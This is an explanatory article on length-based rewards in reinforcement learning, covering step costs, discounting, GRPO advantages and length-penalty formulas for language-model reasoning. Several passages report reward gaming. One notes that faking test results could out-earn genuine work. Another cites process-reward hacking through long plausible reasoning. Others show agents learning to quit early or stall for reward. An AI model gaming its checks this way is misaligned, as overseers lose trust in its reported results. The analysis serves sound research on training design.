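# Length-based rewards in reinforcement learning for multi-step tasks

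## How rewards can depend on the length of a task

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by trial and error. The system acts, a program or a person grades the result with a number called the reward, and training makes highly rewarded behaviour more likely. In a length-based reward, that number also depends on how much the system did along the way, such as how many moves a robot made in a maze or how many web searches an agent ran (an agent here is a language model that can use tools as well as write). The idea is old, and a standard textbook exercise gives a maze-running program −1 for every time step until it escapes, so the quickest escape earns the best score. Language models have made it more important, because every extra word takes computing time and keeps a user waiting.

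### The basic vocabulary

An agent with a search tool might be asked what year a certain bridge opened. The agent's *policy* is the rule that gives each possible next action a probability in each situation. After a fruitless search, for example, the policy might give searching again a probability of 0.7 and guessing a probability of 0.3. Training changes these probabilities. A *trajectory* is one complete attempt, such as searching, opening a page, searching again and answering. Researchers also call it a *rollout* when they sample it for training. Each unit of a trajectory is a *step*, but studies differ in what they count as a unit, which causes problems.

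The *return* is the sum of all rewards along a trajectory. A program that takes 12 moves to leave the maze, with a reward of −1 for each move, has a return of −12. Language models more often learn from an *outcome reward*, a single score at the end, such as 1 if the agent names the right year and 0 if it does not. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) describes this setup for a model that produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The situation is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token, and the reward is zero for every token but the last. The return therefore equals the final score, regardless of how many tokens the model produces.

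A *discount factor*, written γ, makes rewards count for less the later they arrive. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that is two steps away counts for 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 now.

The *advantage* of a trajectory is how much its reward exceeds the expected reward. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, and the agent usually answers such questions correctly 60 percent of the time, a correct answer has an advantage of 0.4 and a wrong one −0.6. Training makes the actions behind a positive advantage more likely and those behind a negative one less likely. Many developers use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which, as Li, Lou and colleagues (2026) note in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, needs no separate model to estimate the expected reward. GRPO samples several trajectories for the same prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each one's reward, and divides by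 the group's standard deviation. If four attempts at the bridge question earn 1, 1, 0 and 0, the average and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1.

### Three places where length can enter

Suppose two routes both solve a task, one in 10 steps and the other in 20. A plain outcome reward gives each a score of 1. A designer who prefers the shorter route can make the reward depend on length in three places.

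One way to make rewards depend on the length of a task is a *step cost*, a small negative reward at every step. If reaching the goal earns 1 and each step earns −0.01, a 10-step route returns 1 − 0.10 = 0.90 and a 20-step route returns 1 − 0.20 = 0.80.

Another is the discount. With γ = 0.99 applied once for every step taken, the short route is worth 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.904 at the start and the long one 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.818. (Many textbooks begin discounting at the second step, which raises both figures by the same one percent.)

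Lastly, the designer can adjust the final score once the trajectory is over and its length is known. *Additive shaping* adds a length term to the task reward. If the task reward is 1, subtracting 0.01 per step gives 0.90 for a 10-step trajectory and 0.80 for a 20-step one. *Multiplicative shaping* multiplies the task reward by a factor that falls with length. A factor of 1 − 0.01 × length gives the same scores in this example.

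On successful routes, then, the methods can look interchangeable. They come apart when an attempt fails.

| Reward | Success, 10 steps | Success, 20 steps | Failure, 5 steps | Failure, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Step cost of 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.80 | −0.05 | −0.20 |
| Discount, γ = 0.99 | 0.904 | 0.818 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.01 per step subtracted at the end | 0.90 | 0.80 | −0.05 | −0.20 |
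| Final score × (1 − 0.01 × length) | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0 | 0 |

Under a step cost, or a penalty subtracted at the end, a quick failure scores higher than a slow one, so a policy that rarely succeeds can raise its score by giving up sooner. Discounting and multiplication give every failure a score of zero, and so does a *gated penalty*, which subtracts for length only when the attempt succeeded. That doesn't make these three methods safe in general, and the proofs about discounting hold only under certain conditions. In this table, the step cost and the end penalty give the same total but at different times, which affects how training assigns credit to individual steps.

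The size of a step penalty or discount matters as much as where it is applied. If success earns a reward of 1, a penalty of 0.01 per step is mild over 20 steps, but over 200 steps it reduces the score for a success to −1, well below the −0.05 an agent gets for giving up after five steps. Similarly, a discount of 0.99 per step is mild if each step is a web search, but if each step is a token, the reward for a correct 1,000-token answer is worth only about 0.00004 at the start.

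### What "length" measures

The length of a task can be measured in tokens, turns, tool calls or elapsed time. Tokens measure how much text the model processes, and they account for most of the computing cost. In a turn, the model writes something and then waits for a reply from a user or a tool. A tool call is a single request to an outside program such as a search engine, and one turn can contain several. Elapsed time is how long the user waits, which depends partly on things outside the model, such as a slow website.

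The four measures mostly rise and fall together when an agent does one thing at a time, but they can move in different directions when it works in parallel. In *W&D*, Lin, Liew and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5 answer 100 questions from BrowseComp, a test of facts that are hard to find on the web, first with one tool call per turn and then with at least three. With a cap of 100 turns per question, the average number of turns fell from 45.7 to 23.8, while accuracy was about the same, at 66 and 68 percent. Tool calls must have risen from around 45 per question to around 70, if the model obeyed the instruction. The single-call agent took 1,522.6 seconds per question and cost $102.5 per hundred questions, compared with 904.2 seconds and $65.7 for a three-call run that scored 68 percent. Three-call runs reached that score at two different caps, and Lin and colleagues do not specify which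 one they timed. A penalty on tool calls could have steered training towards the slower, more expensive agent.

A method that takes less time can use tokens less efficiently. *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking* (2026) compared two ways for a model to use its tokens on competitive programming problems. The model could work in sequence, checking and refining one solution for up to 16 rounds, or in parallel, writing up to 16 separate solutions and keeping the one that scored best on verification. The parallel method took less time, but with 160,000 tokens it scored about 0.45, compared with about 0.49 for the sequential method.

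Parallel work can save tokens as well as time. A model usually rereads the whole record of its attempt at every turn, so fewer turns can mean far fewer tokens read. *E-Bench* (2026), a comparison of tool-using models that counts tokens read as well as tokens written, reports an average of 0.44 million tokens per task for models that made at least four calls per turn, and 1.18 million for two models that made about two. Those models also differ in many other ways, so the gap is weak evidence that parallel calls reduce token use. Parallel work can also save neither tokens nor time. In *Towards Multi-Turn Dialog Systems for Industrial Asset Operations and Maintenance* (2026), the outputs of parallel calls accumulated in the model's input, which grew 59 percent larger per call to the model than under a plan-then-execute design. The model itself slowed down, and the risk of running out of time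 did not fall.

When a system divides a task among several agents, the task's length can be measured by its *critical path*, which counts only the steps that add to the waiting time. *From Delegation to Coordination* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines this as the main agent's own steps plus, for each group of helpers working at the same time, the steps of the slowest helper. If the main agent takes 4 steps, one of which launches three helpers that need 10, 8 and 3 steps, the total work is 25 steps and the critical path is 14. Adding a fourth helper that needs 9 steps raises the total to 34 but leaves the critical path at 14. *Kimi K2.5* (2026), the technical report on a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, describes training under a limit on critical steps instead of total steps, to encourage parallel work. That is a sensible choice if the aim is a quick answer, but it does little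 to limit the total cost of running the agents.

### Why efficiency needs a reward

An outcome reward gives a 10-step success and a 20-step success the same score. Under GRPO, if all four attempts at a question succeed, every reward equals the average and every advantage is zero, so the policy learns nothing from the group, even if one attempt took twenty times as long as another. If the reward instead drops by 0.01 per step, and two attempts take 10 steps and two take 20, the rewards become 0.90, 0.90, 0.80 and 0.80. Because GRPO divides each reward's difference from the average by the standard deviation, even this small penalty produces advantages of +1, +1, −1 and −1, as large as the ones that separated right from wrong in the bridge example.

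Even when the reward does not directly depend on length, trajectories often grow longer during training instead of varying without a trend. Li and colleagues call this *length inflation* when quality does not improve in proportion, and they trace it to two causes. When the reward comes from a model trained to imitate human preferences, that model may score wordy answers higher, and the policy learns to produce them. When the reward comes from a checker that compares answers with a known solution, padding does not raise the reward, but extra reasoning may still slightly raise the chance of success. For example, if 2,000 tokens of reasoning succeed 80 percent of the time and 6,000 tokens succeed 81 percent of the time, an outcome reward favours the longer reasoning because it does not penalize the extra 4,000 tokens.

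Li and colleagues found that adding a length factor to the reward shortened a model's answers by more than half on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, without lowering its score. With ordinary GRPO, the model averaged 5,788 tokens per answer and scored 87.2. With the length factor, it averaged 2,405 tokens and scored 88.7.

On other tasks, greater length does help. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reports in *How we built our multi-agent research system* that the number of tokens used explained 80 percent of the variation in performance on BrowseComp. This is a correlation, but it is plausible that using more tokens helps on a test that consists of searching for information. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) reports that, across models trained to different lengths, the accuracy of a single answer peaked at a middle length and then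 levelled off or fell. However, the answer a model gave most often over repeated tries kept improving with length, even where single answers had stopped improving. The same extra reasoning may therefore be wasted for a user who asks once but useful to one who samples many answers and takes the most common.

Length can also be controlled without a length term. Wu and colleagues trained teams of agents in three ways, each rewarding only the correctness of the final answer. On a fixed validation set, two of the variants developed much longer critical paths, one of them with little gain in accuracy. The third kept helpers from earning credit for misleading reports or blame for useful ones, and it gained 6.78 percentage points in accuracy with its critical path roughly unchanged. Some inflation may therefore come from rewarding the wrong steps, but the evidence is mixed. On BrowseComp, one of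 the two variants that had grown longer in validation finished with a shorter path than the model it started from.

### Two questions for the evidence

Evidence that a length-based reward works must show how much it reduces length *at equal success*. A cut in length means little if accuracy fell with it, and an easy test can hide the fall. Li and colleagues also trained a model with a fixed limit of 4,000 tokens per answer. On MATH500, this model used a quarter as many tokens as one trained with ordinary GRPO and scored only 0.7 points lower. On the harder competition problems of AIME 2024, the same limit lowered the score from 41.0 to 32.5.

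A penalty on tool calls can also discourage useful steps, because some steps that look redundant are checks. Lin and colleagues describe a question about tuition fees at Virginia Tech, where the tool for reading web pages failed to retrieve a document and its summarising model made up an answer. The agent with one call per turn accepted that answer, but the agent with parallel calls had requested the same information several times, got conflicting answers, and searched again until it found the real figures. A penalty on tool calls lowers the agent's reward every time it makes such repeated requests, including on questions where the tool works and the agent could skip them without making its answer worse.

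## What theory says about step costs and discounting

Few policies succeed every time, so a designer who adds a discount or a step cost needs to know how much success the agent will give up for shorter attempts. With discounting, this depends mainly on how close γ is to 1, while with step costs it also depends on whether the agent can end the attempt at any time.

### Discounting and the success rate

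Suppose a task pays 1 for a correct result and 0 for anything else, and discounting starts at the second step. Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, show that when γ is close to 1, a policy's average discounted reward is approximately

p × (1 − (1 − γ)(L − 1)),

where p is the policy's success rate and L is the average length of its successful trajectories. The error is at most ½(H − 1)(H − 2)(1 − γ)², where H, the *horizon*, is the largest number of steps the task allows.

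As γ approaches 1, the length term shrinks towards zero, but a difference in success rate keeps its full effect. The formula doesn't include the length of failed trajectories, so discounting gives the agent no reason to end a hopeless attempt early.

Ayoub and colleagues make this precise with an idea that David Blackwell introduced in 1962. A policy is *Blackwell optimal* if, for some threshold below 1, it earns the highest discounted reward at every γ between that threshold and 1. They prove that on success-or-failure tasks, a Blackwell optimal policy has the highest possible success rate. Among policies with that rate, it also takes the fewest steps on average when it succeeds.

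The proof is by contradiction. Suppose another policy succeeded one percentage point more often than a Blackwell optimal policy. Even if it took longer, the return it lost to discounting over the extra steps would approach 0 as γ approaches 1, while its advantage of 0.01 would remain. For γ close enough to 1, it would therefore have a higher return, which contradicts the definition of Blackwell optimality. Now suppose the other policy had the same success rate but took fewer steps to succeed. Its advantage in return would be proportional to 1 − γ, while the approximation error is proportional to (1 − γ)², which shrinks faster. It would therefore again have a higher return for γ close enough to 1.

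This leaves open whether a Blackwell optimal policy exists. Ayoub and colleagues prove that one does if the horizon and the number of policies are both finite. A policy's discounted reward is its chance of succeeding at step 1, plus γ times its chance of succeeding at step 2, plus γ² times its chance at step 3, and so on up to the horizon. This is a polynomial in γ, and two different polynomials can cross only finitely many times. With finitely many policies, there is therefore a last crossing below 1, and the ranking of policies is the same for every γ between that crossing and 1. With infinitely many policies, there could be crossings arbitrarily close to 1, and then no such range would exist. Grand-Clément and Petrik named the point where the range begins the *Blackwell discount factor* in *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (2023).

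### How close to 1 is close enough

Ayoub and colleagues illustrate the threshold with a small task and three policies, and the table adds numbers to their example. The reliable policy always succeeds and takes three or four steps with equal probability. The slow policy also always succeeds, but takes four steps 80 percent of the time and three steps otherwise. The hasty policy stops after two steps and succeeds 90 percent of the time.

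| Policy | Success rate | Average length | Value at γ = 0.90 | Value at γ = 0.95 | Value at γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable | 100% | 3.5 | 0.770 | 0.880 | 0.975 |
| Slow | 100% | 3.8 | 0.745 | 0.866 | 0.972 |
| Hasty | 90% | 2 | 0.810 | 0.855 | 0.891 |

The reliable policy beats the slow one at every discount, which is how a designer would want the tie broken. It beats the hasty one only when 0.5γ² + 0.5γ³ > 0.9γ, which simplifies to γ + γ² > 1.8 and holds when γ is above about 0.932. Below that, the hasty policy is best, even though it fails one time in ten.

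The threshold depends on how much less often the hasty policy succeeds and how many steps it saves. If it succeeds 90 percent as often and finishes d steps sooner, the reliable policy has the higher discounted return only when γ^d is above 0.9. With d = 15, γ must be above 0.993. With d = 1,500, a modest difference if each step is a token, γ must be above 0.99993. *Issues concerning realizability of Blackwell optimal policies in reinforcement learning* (2019) derives a threshold of the same form for an agent that can stay put and collect a small reward at every step, or travel D steps to a place where the reward is larger. The threshold is the D-th root of the ratio of the small reward to the large one. If the small reward is half the large one, γ must be above 0.933 at a distance of 10 steps and above 0.9993 at 1,000. For any fixed γ below 1, the agent does better to stay put if the distance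 is long enough.

This makes a single γ for many tasks risky. Ayoub and colleagues point out that any finite set of tasks has a safe γ, because any value above the highest individual threshold works for all of them. But that threshold depends on the most demanding task, and a designer rarely knows which task that is. A γ of 0.999 is safe if a cautious method takes 15 extra steps to raise the success rate by ten points. If caution takes 1,500 extra steps, the same γ multiplies the reward by 0.22, so a quick guess that is right a quarter of the time earns more on average than a slow method that never fails. A γ chosen for the longest tasks also leaves only a tiny reward for saving a few steps on a short one.

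A cruder guarantee holds even when the threshold is unknown. If H is the step limit, a success is worth between γ^(H−1) and 1. The policy with the highest discounted reward therefore has a success rate at least γ^(H−1) times that of the most successful policy. With a limit of 1,000 steps and γ = 0.99999, this factor is 0.99, so discounting lowers the success rate by at most 1% of its maximum.

### Step costs also charge for failures

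Under a step cost of c and no discount, a policy's average reward is p − c × M, where M is the average length of all its trajectories, including failures. Ayoub and colleagues describe a small step cost as equivalent to discounting in their setting. They are right about the main point, since for small enough c the best policy again maximizes success first, but the two methods can break ties differently. Suppose two policies both succeed half the time. The first takes 10 steps when it succeeds and 100 when it fails, and the second takes 12 when it succeeds and 3 when it fails. Discounting favours the first because its successes are shorter. A step cost favours the second, which averages 7.5 steps per attempt instead of 55. A designer who pays for computing time would probably prefer the step cost.

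Discounting and step costs can lead to exactly the same choices when every action always has the same effect. Koenig (1997), in *Goal-Directed Acting with Incomplete Information*, studied this case for Q-learning, which stores an estimate of future reward for each action in each state. An action that puts the agent on a d-step route to the goal is worth γ^(d−1) under a discounted goal reward, and −d under an undiscounted cost of 1 per step. Both values rise as the route gets shorter, so two learners that start from matching estimates choose the same actions throughout.

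Step costs and discounting can favour different routes when the number of steps depends on chance. Suppose one route always takes 10 steps, and another takes 1 step or 21 with equal probability, for an average of 11. A step cost favours the 10-step route. Discounting with γ = 0.9 favours the gamble, which is worth 0.56 against 0.39 for the certain route, because a very quick success gains more value than a very slow one loses. Koenig and Liu (2002), in *The Interaction of Representations and Planning Objectives for Decision-Theoretic Planning Tasks*, interpret discounting as a form of optimism about risk. They studied robots that can fall into traps, such as staircases they can't climb back up. If any plan is certain to reach the goal, the plan with the highest expected reward under an undiscounted step cost is also certain to reach it. With discounting, it may not be. For a robot trapped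 forever, a step cost of 1 adds up without limit, but with γ = 0.99 the discounted total never exceeds 100, and a risky shortcut may be worth that.

On this evidence, an undiscounted step cost looks like the safer choice. But while a robot at the bottom of a staircase keeps incurring the step cost, an agent built on a language model can usually avoid further penalties by writing a final answer, even a bad one.

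### When giving up pays

Suppose an attempt takes n steps on average and succeeds with probability p, and the agent could instead give up after k steps. Trying earns p − cn and giving up earns −ck, so trying pays only if

p > c × (n − k).

If success earns a reward of 1, each step costs 0.01, and the agent can quit after one step, a 20-step attempt is better than quitting only when its success rate is above 19 percent. For a 50-step attempt, the threshold is 49 percent. Beyond 101 steps, quitting is better even if success is certain. Discounting has no such break-even point, because any chance of a discounted reward is better than the zero reward for quitting.

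Quitting is sometimes the right choice. If a success is worth only a hundred steps of computing, an agent with a 10 percent chance of succeeding in 20 steps should stop. But p is the current policy's success rate. An agent that solves a kind of problem 10 percent of the time today might reach 60 percent with practice, and the step cost trains it not to practise. Adding a penalty f whenever the agent finishes without success lowers the break-even rate to c(n − k)/(1 + f). With f = 1, the 20-step attempt needs a success rate of only 9.5 percent.

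GRPO can make quitting more attractive than the formula suggests. If four attempts at a question all fail, two after 5 steps and two after 20, dividing by the standard deviation gives the quick failures an advantage of +1, as large as a correct answer might get in another group. A policy that succeeds 30 percent of the time is well above the 19 percent break-even rate, but 24 percent of its groups of four will contain only failures.

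*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) reports the same problem in imitation learning, where a robot learns by copying an expert. In the methods studied, a classifier is trained to distinguish the robot's actions from the expert's, and the robot gets a higher reward at each step when the classifier rates its action as more like the expert's. These methods implicitly assign zero reward after an attempt ends. A formula that produces only negative step rewards therefore lets the robot improve its score by ending the attempt early, whether or not it behaves like the expert, while one that produces only positive rewards lets it gain by stalling.

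The paper's example of stalling has two ordinary states and a goal. The expert goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal. A fully trained classifier would give a reward of about 0.3 for the first move, 0.477 for the second, and close to nothing for going back from state 2 to state 1. With γ = 0.99, the expert's route earns a discounted total of about 0.77. A robot that goes back once and repeats the first move before going to the goal earns about 1.06.

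The sign of the reward can matter more than what the classifier has learned. Kostrikov and colleagues trained a simulated hopping robot with an untrained classifier that gave every action the same positive reward. The robot reached about a third of the expert's score without any demonstrations, because success in that task depends mostly on staying upright for longer. The same reward formula failed completely on tasks where a robot arm had to reach or push a block quickly, even with 600 demonstrations.

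A good score on one task can therefore hide the bias. *DERAIL* (2020), a set of diagnostic tests for this kind of learning, includes a matched pair of tasks that expose it. Every step earns +1 in the first task, so the agent should keep going, and −1 in the second, so it should stop. A learner with a built-in tendency to stop early will do badly on the first and well on the second.

Kostrikov and colleagues corrected the bias by learning a reward for the state that follows the end of an attempt, so that stopping earns reward only if the expert would have stopped there too. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) argues that this correction can still hinder learning when an attempt can end in several ways and only some of them complete the task. This is the case for agents that answer questions, since a right answer, a guess and an apology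 all end the attempt.

### Why a length penalty can't leave the best policy unchanged

Designers often add rewards for intermediate progress, and there is a known way to do this without changing which policy is best. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, attach a number called a potential, written Φ, to every state. Each move then earns an extra reward of γ times the new state's potential minus the old state's potential. Without discounting, the extra rewards over a trajectory of T steps add up to

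(Φ₁ − Φ₀) + (Φ₂ − Φ₁) + … + (Φ_T − Φ_{T−1}) = Φ_T − Φ₀.

Each intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only the first and last potentials remain in the sum. If the potential is zero wherever a trajectory can end, the total is −Φ₀, which is the same for every trajectory from that starting point. The intermediate terms also cancel with discounting.

In a maze, the potential could be −0.01 times the distance to the exit. From a start 10 moves away, a direct route earns +0.01 ten times, or 0.10 in total. A 20-move route with 15 moves towards the exit and 5 away from it also earns 0.15 − 0.05 = 0.10. The agent gets useful feedback at every move, but no lasting reason to prefer the direct route. A learned prediction of how many steps remain can serve as a potential in the same way.

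Ng and colleagues also prove that any added reward that isn't potential-based can make a worse policy look best in some task, unless the designer knows more about the task. Potential-based rewards preserve the whole set of best policies, as *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) notes in extending the theorem, so they can't break ties between short and long successes. A length penalty has to break those ties to do its job, so it can't be potential-based.

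A step cost can be written as a potential, but only if the end of the trajectory cancels it. A language model's state includes all the text so far, so the potential can depend on the text's length. With Φ = −0.01 × length, each step before the last receives a penalty of 0.01. But the potential has to return to zero at the end, so the last step of a 20-step trajectory receives a reward equal to all the earlier penalties combined.

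*Preventing Process Reward Model Hacking When Training Large Language Models* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to rewards for individual lines of reasoning. It analyses about 84,000 answers in which each line was scored +1 or −1. Adding these scores to the reward for a correct answer favoured long, plausible reasoning even when it didn't lead to a correct answer, and 3.2 percent of the answers were wrong but had the top score for their question. One of the paper's corrections subtracts an answer's average line score from each of its lines, so that the extra rewards add up to zero. With this correction, no wrong answer had the top score. The same correction would cancel a constant step cost of −0.01, because it would subtract the average, also −0.01, from every step.

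### Step costs and exploration

A length penalty changes what the agent is trained to do, but a step cost can also help the agent find the goal in the first place. *Complexity Analysis of Real-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Koenig and Simmons, 1993) showed this for Q-learning in tasks where every action has a fixed effect that the agent doesn't know in advance. If all the value estimates start at zero and the only reward is at the goal, every estimate stays at zero until the agent first reaches the goal. Until then, the agent has nothing to guide it and does no better than wandering at random, so the average number of moves needed to reach the goal can grow exponentially with the number of states.

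For example, each room in a row of 20 might have two doors, one leading forward and the other leading back to the start. An agent that picks doors at random needs 20 correct choices in a row, which takes about 2.1 million moves on average.

With a cost of 1 per move, the estimate for an action drops below zero as soon as the agent tries it. Untried actions stay at zero and look better, so the agent works through them systematically. In *The Effect of Representation and Knowledge on Goal-Directed Exploration with Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms* (1996), Koenig and Simmons describe the step cost as a simple change in the reward that makes the problem tractable. The worst-case number of moves grows with the cube of the number of states, n. In *Exploration with and without a Map*, they also prove that no method without prior knowledge has a better worst-case growth rate. On one layout, any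 such method can need (n³ − n)/6 moves, which is 166,650 for 100 states.

Koenig gets the same cubic limit without a step cost if the goal reward is discounted and the estimates start at 1, an overly optimistic value that experience then lowers. Wiewiora proves in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that raising the starting estimates has the same effect on learning as adding a potential-based reward. If the potential is 1 everywhere except at the end and γ = 0.99, that reward is −0.01 for each step before the last and −1 for the last step, however the attempt ends. Its discounted total is −1 regardless of the attempt's length, so the agent is encouraged to explore but gains nothing by quitting. The discount on the goal reward still favours short routes.

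These results assume that the agent can get from any state to any other and that the task ends only at the goal. In *Revisiting Sparse Rewards for Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning*, Vasan, Wang and colleagues (2024) kept the second condition when they trained robots with a reward of −1 per step. If an arm ran out of time, they moved it to a new starting position, left the goal where it was, and subtracted a penalty for the time the reset took, so the penalties stopped only when the arm reached the goal. For example, with a limit of 100 steps and a reset penalty of 20, an arm that timed out three times and then succeeded in 25 steps would score −385.

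They compared the step cost with two other rewards on a simulated two-jointed arm. One was based on distance to the target, and the other gave +1 for each step inside it. The step cost was the slowest to learn from, but its trained policies reached the target about three times as fast as the others on the easy version of the task and about twice as fast on the hard one. They also matched or beat the distance-trained policies on the distance-based reward. Some of this advantage may come from the rules for ending an attempt, since the step-cost arm had to arrive almost at a standstill to finish, while the other arms always ran for 1,000 steps. Still, the result is good evidence that a plain step cost can beat more detailed guidance when the agent can't end an attempt without finishing the task.

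Success depended on the untrained policy reaching the goal by luck often enough. Vasan and colleagues treated reaching it 10 times in 20,000 steps as enough, and all four physical robots they then trained learned their tasks. The time limit for each try affected this rate. On one robot arm, random movement hit the target 13 times with a 6-second limit and about 8 times with a 30-second limit. A longer limit gives each try more time but also lets the arm stay stuck longer in a useless position.

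### From the best policy to a trained model

The discounting theorem assumes a finite set of policies, but a language model's weights can vary continuously. Ayoub and colleagues get around this by considering a model that always chooses the most probable next token, as users might run it. With a limited vocabulary and length, only finitely many such policies exist. They also calculate a value of γ that is guaranteed to be high enough, but it is impractically high. For a task with ten states, no randomness and a single starting point, their formula requires γ to be within about 10⁻¹⁵⁴ of 1, so close that ordinary computer arithmetic would round it to 1. The real threshold may be much lower, as it is in the three-policy example, but the theorem doesn't help find it.

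In practice, γ is chosen by trial, lowering it until training accuracy starts to fall below that of a model trained without a discount. This checks only the average over all the training tasks, so a γ that lowers accuracy on a few long problems could still pass if accuracy on the rest rose slightly.

The proofs also describe the best policy, which training by sampling may not find. In one experiment by Ayoub and colleagues, with a small model and a limit of 1,536 tokens, 1 − γ was never more than 0.0000005. By the crude guarantee above, the best policy under such a weak discount gives up less than 0.08 percent of its successes. They report that stronger discounts in this range can still reduce accuracy, and they attribute this to the trade-off in the theory, but any loss bigger than 0.08 percent must have another cause. A likely one is GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which magnifies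 even tiny differences in length. Ayoub and colleagues also warn that a policy that changes too quickly can learn to stop early and lose the ability to reason, so they add a penalty for moving too far from a recent copy of the model.

Sampling also limits what a model can learn from a length-based reward. If a six-step solution exists but the model only produces solutions of 15 steps or more, the reward can favour nothing shorter than 15 steps. The p in the formula is the rate at which trajectories pass the checker, which may differ from the rate at which they complete the task. If writing a program that fakes its test results passes as often as a genuine attempt and takes fewer steps, faking has the higher expected return for every γ below 1.

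## Length penalty formulas and the learning signal they produce

The theorems about discounting and step costs rank policies by their average reward. GRPO instead compares a group of attempts at the same question, so a penalty too small to change which policy is best can still determine what the model learns from that group.

### The main formulas

The table gives the main length terms for single answers in one notation. R is the task reward, usually 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. ℓ is the answer's length in tokens, T is a length limit or target, and α sets the strength of the length term.

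The min-max term comes from *Kimi k1.5* (2025), the technical report on an earlier Moonshot model. *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently* (Arora and Zanette, 2025) uses a sigmoid, an S-shaped function s that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. *Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) proposes the LASER step bonus. GR³ is the length factor that Li and colleagues used to shorten answers on MATH500. L1 and DAPO are other training methods. The last row is the discount that Ayoub and colleagues apply to reasoning tokens.

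| Length term | Reward | Form | Gated? | Length compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Min-max | R + α × (0.5 − (ℓ − ℓmin)/(ℓmax − ℓmin)), where the bracket can't exceed 0 for a failure | Additive | Partly | The group's shortest and longest answers |
| L1 target | R − α × (distance between ℓ and T) | Additive | No | A target given with the question |
| DAPO soft limit | R − α × p, where p rises from 0 at length T − C to 1 at length T | Additive | No | A fixed limit |
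| Truncation | R if ℓ ≤ T, otherwise 0 | Multiplicative, with a factor of 1 or 0 | Yes | A fixed limit |
| Sigmoid on successes | R × (1 − α × s((ℓ − m)/d)) | Multiplicative | Yes | Mean m and standard deviation d of the group's successful lengths |
| LASER step bonus | R + α for a success with ℓ ≤ T, otherwise R | Additive | Yes | A fixed limit |
| GR³ factor | R × 1/(1 + α × ℓ/ℓ̄) | Multiplicative | In effect | The group's mean length, ℓ̄ |
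| Discount | R × γ^ℓ | Multiplicative | In effect | Nothing |

The min-max term is only partly gated by correctness, because a wrong answer earns no bonus for being short but can still be penalized for being long. Suppose four answers have 1,000, 2,000, 3,000 and 6,000 tokens. If all four are right, their length terms are 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and −0.5, before multiplying by α. If all four are wrong, the terms are 0, 0, 0 and −0.5.

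The L1 target penalizes answers that are too short as well as those that are too long, so it controls length without always reducing it. The L1-Max variant multiplies correctness by a score between 0 and 1 that depends on the target, so wrong answers get 0. DAPO's limit doesn't affect most answers. With T = 8,000 and C = 2,000, the penalty starts at 6,000 tokens and reaches half its full size at 7,000.

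Truncation treats a correct answer that is one token over the limit as a wrong one. LASER avoids this by giving every correct answer the full task reward and adding a bonus, usually 0.5, to those within the limit. GR³ has no limit and instead reduces the reward gradually as answers get longer relative to the average. With α = 0.33, which Li and colleagues used for mathematics, a correct answer of average length keeps 75 percent of its reward and one twice as long keeps 60 percent.

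### Adding and multiplying

Li and colleagues show that gating and multiplying are the same operation when the task reward can only be 0 or 1. Multiplying a success by 0.8 gives the same score as subtracting 0.2 from it, and a failure scores 0 either way.

Gated and multiplicative length penalties behave differently when the reward can take intermediate values, for example when a model trained on human preferences scores chat answers. A gate then needs a threshold. Suppose it subtracts a length penalty of 0.2 from scores above 0.5. An answer scoring 0.51 drops to 0.31, while a slightly worse answer of the same length keeps its score of 0.49, so training favors the worse answer. Multiplying both scores by 0.8 instead gives 0.408 and 0.392, which preserves their order. When Li and colleagues tried several thresholds in chat training, all of them did worse than ordinary GRPO.

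Multiplicative length penalties work only when rewards are zero or more. Liu and colleagues score a wrong answer −0.5. Multiplying that score by a length factor of 0.9 for a short failure and 0.6 for a long one would give −0.45 and −0.30, so training would favour long failures.

### When every attempt fails

Li and colleagues work out the advantage that GRPO computes for an additive length term. Let S be the length score, which is higher for shorter answers, and let μ and σ stand for the group's averages and standard deviations. Their Proposition 3.1 gives

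advantage = [(R − μ_R) + α(S − μ_S)] / √(σ_R² + α²σ_S² + 2ασ_RS),

where σ_RS is the covariance of R and S, a measure of whether right answers tend to be short.

If every attempt fails, R is the same for all of them, so R − μ_R, σ_R and σ_RS are all zero. The advantage is then α(S − μ_S) divided by ασ_S. The α cancels, leaving (S − μ_S)/σ_S, however small the penalty is.

The table shows this for four failed attempts, first with a penalty of 0.01 per thousand tokens and then with a penalty a thousand times smaller.

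| Length of failed attempt | Reward, larger penalty | Reward, smaller penalty | Advantage in both cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tokens | −0.01 | −0.00001 | +1.07 |
| 2,000 tokens | −0.02 | −0.00002 | +0.53 |
| 3,000 tokens | −0.03 | −0.00003 | 0 |
| 6,000 tokens | −0.06 | −0.00006 | −1.60 |

When every response in a group fails, the length penalty trains the model only to write less. Such groups are common on hard questions. If the model solves a question 10 percent of the time, 43 percent of its groups of eight responses contain only failures.

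Under GRPO, the min-max term would give these four attempts advantages of +0.58, +0.58, +0.58 and −1.73, again for any α. The training method in *Kimi k1.5* avoids this because it subtracts the average reward but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Its advantages would be +0.125α three times and −0.375α once, so a small α gives a small learning signal. Moonshot also left out the length term at the start of training, because early experiments suggested that the term slowed learning.

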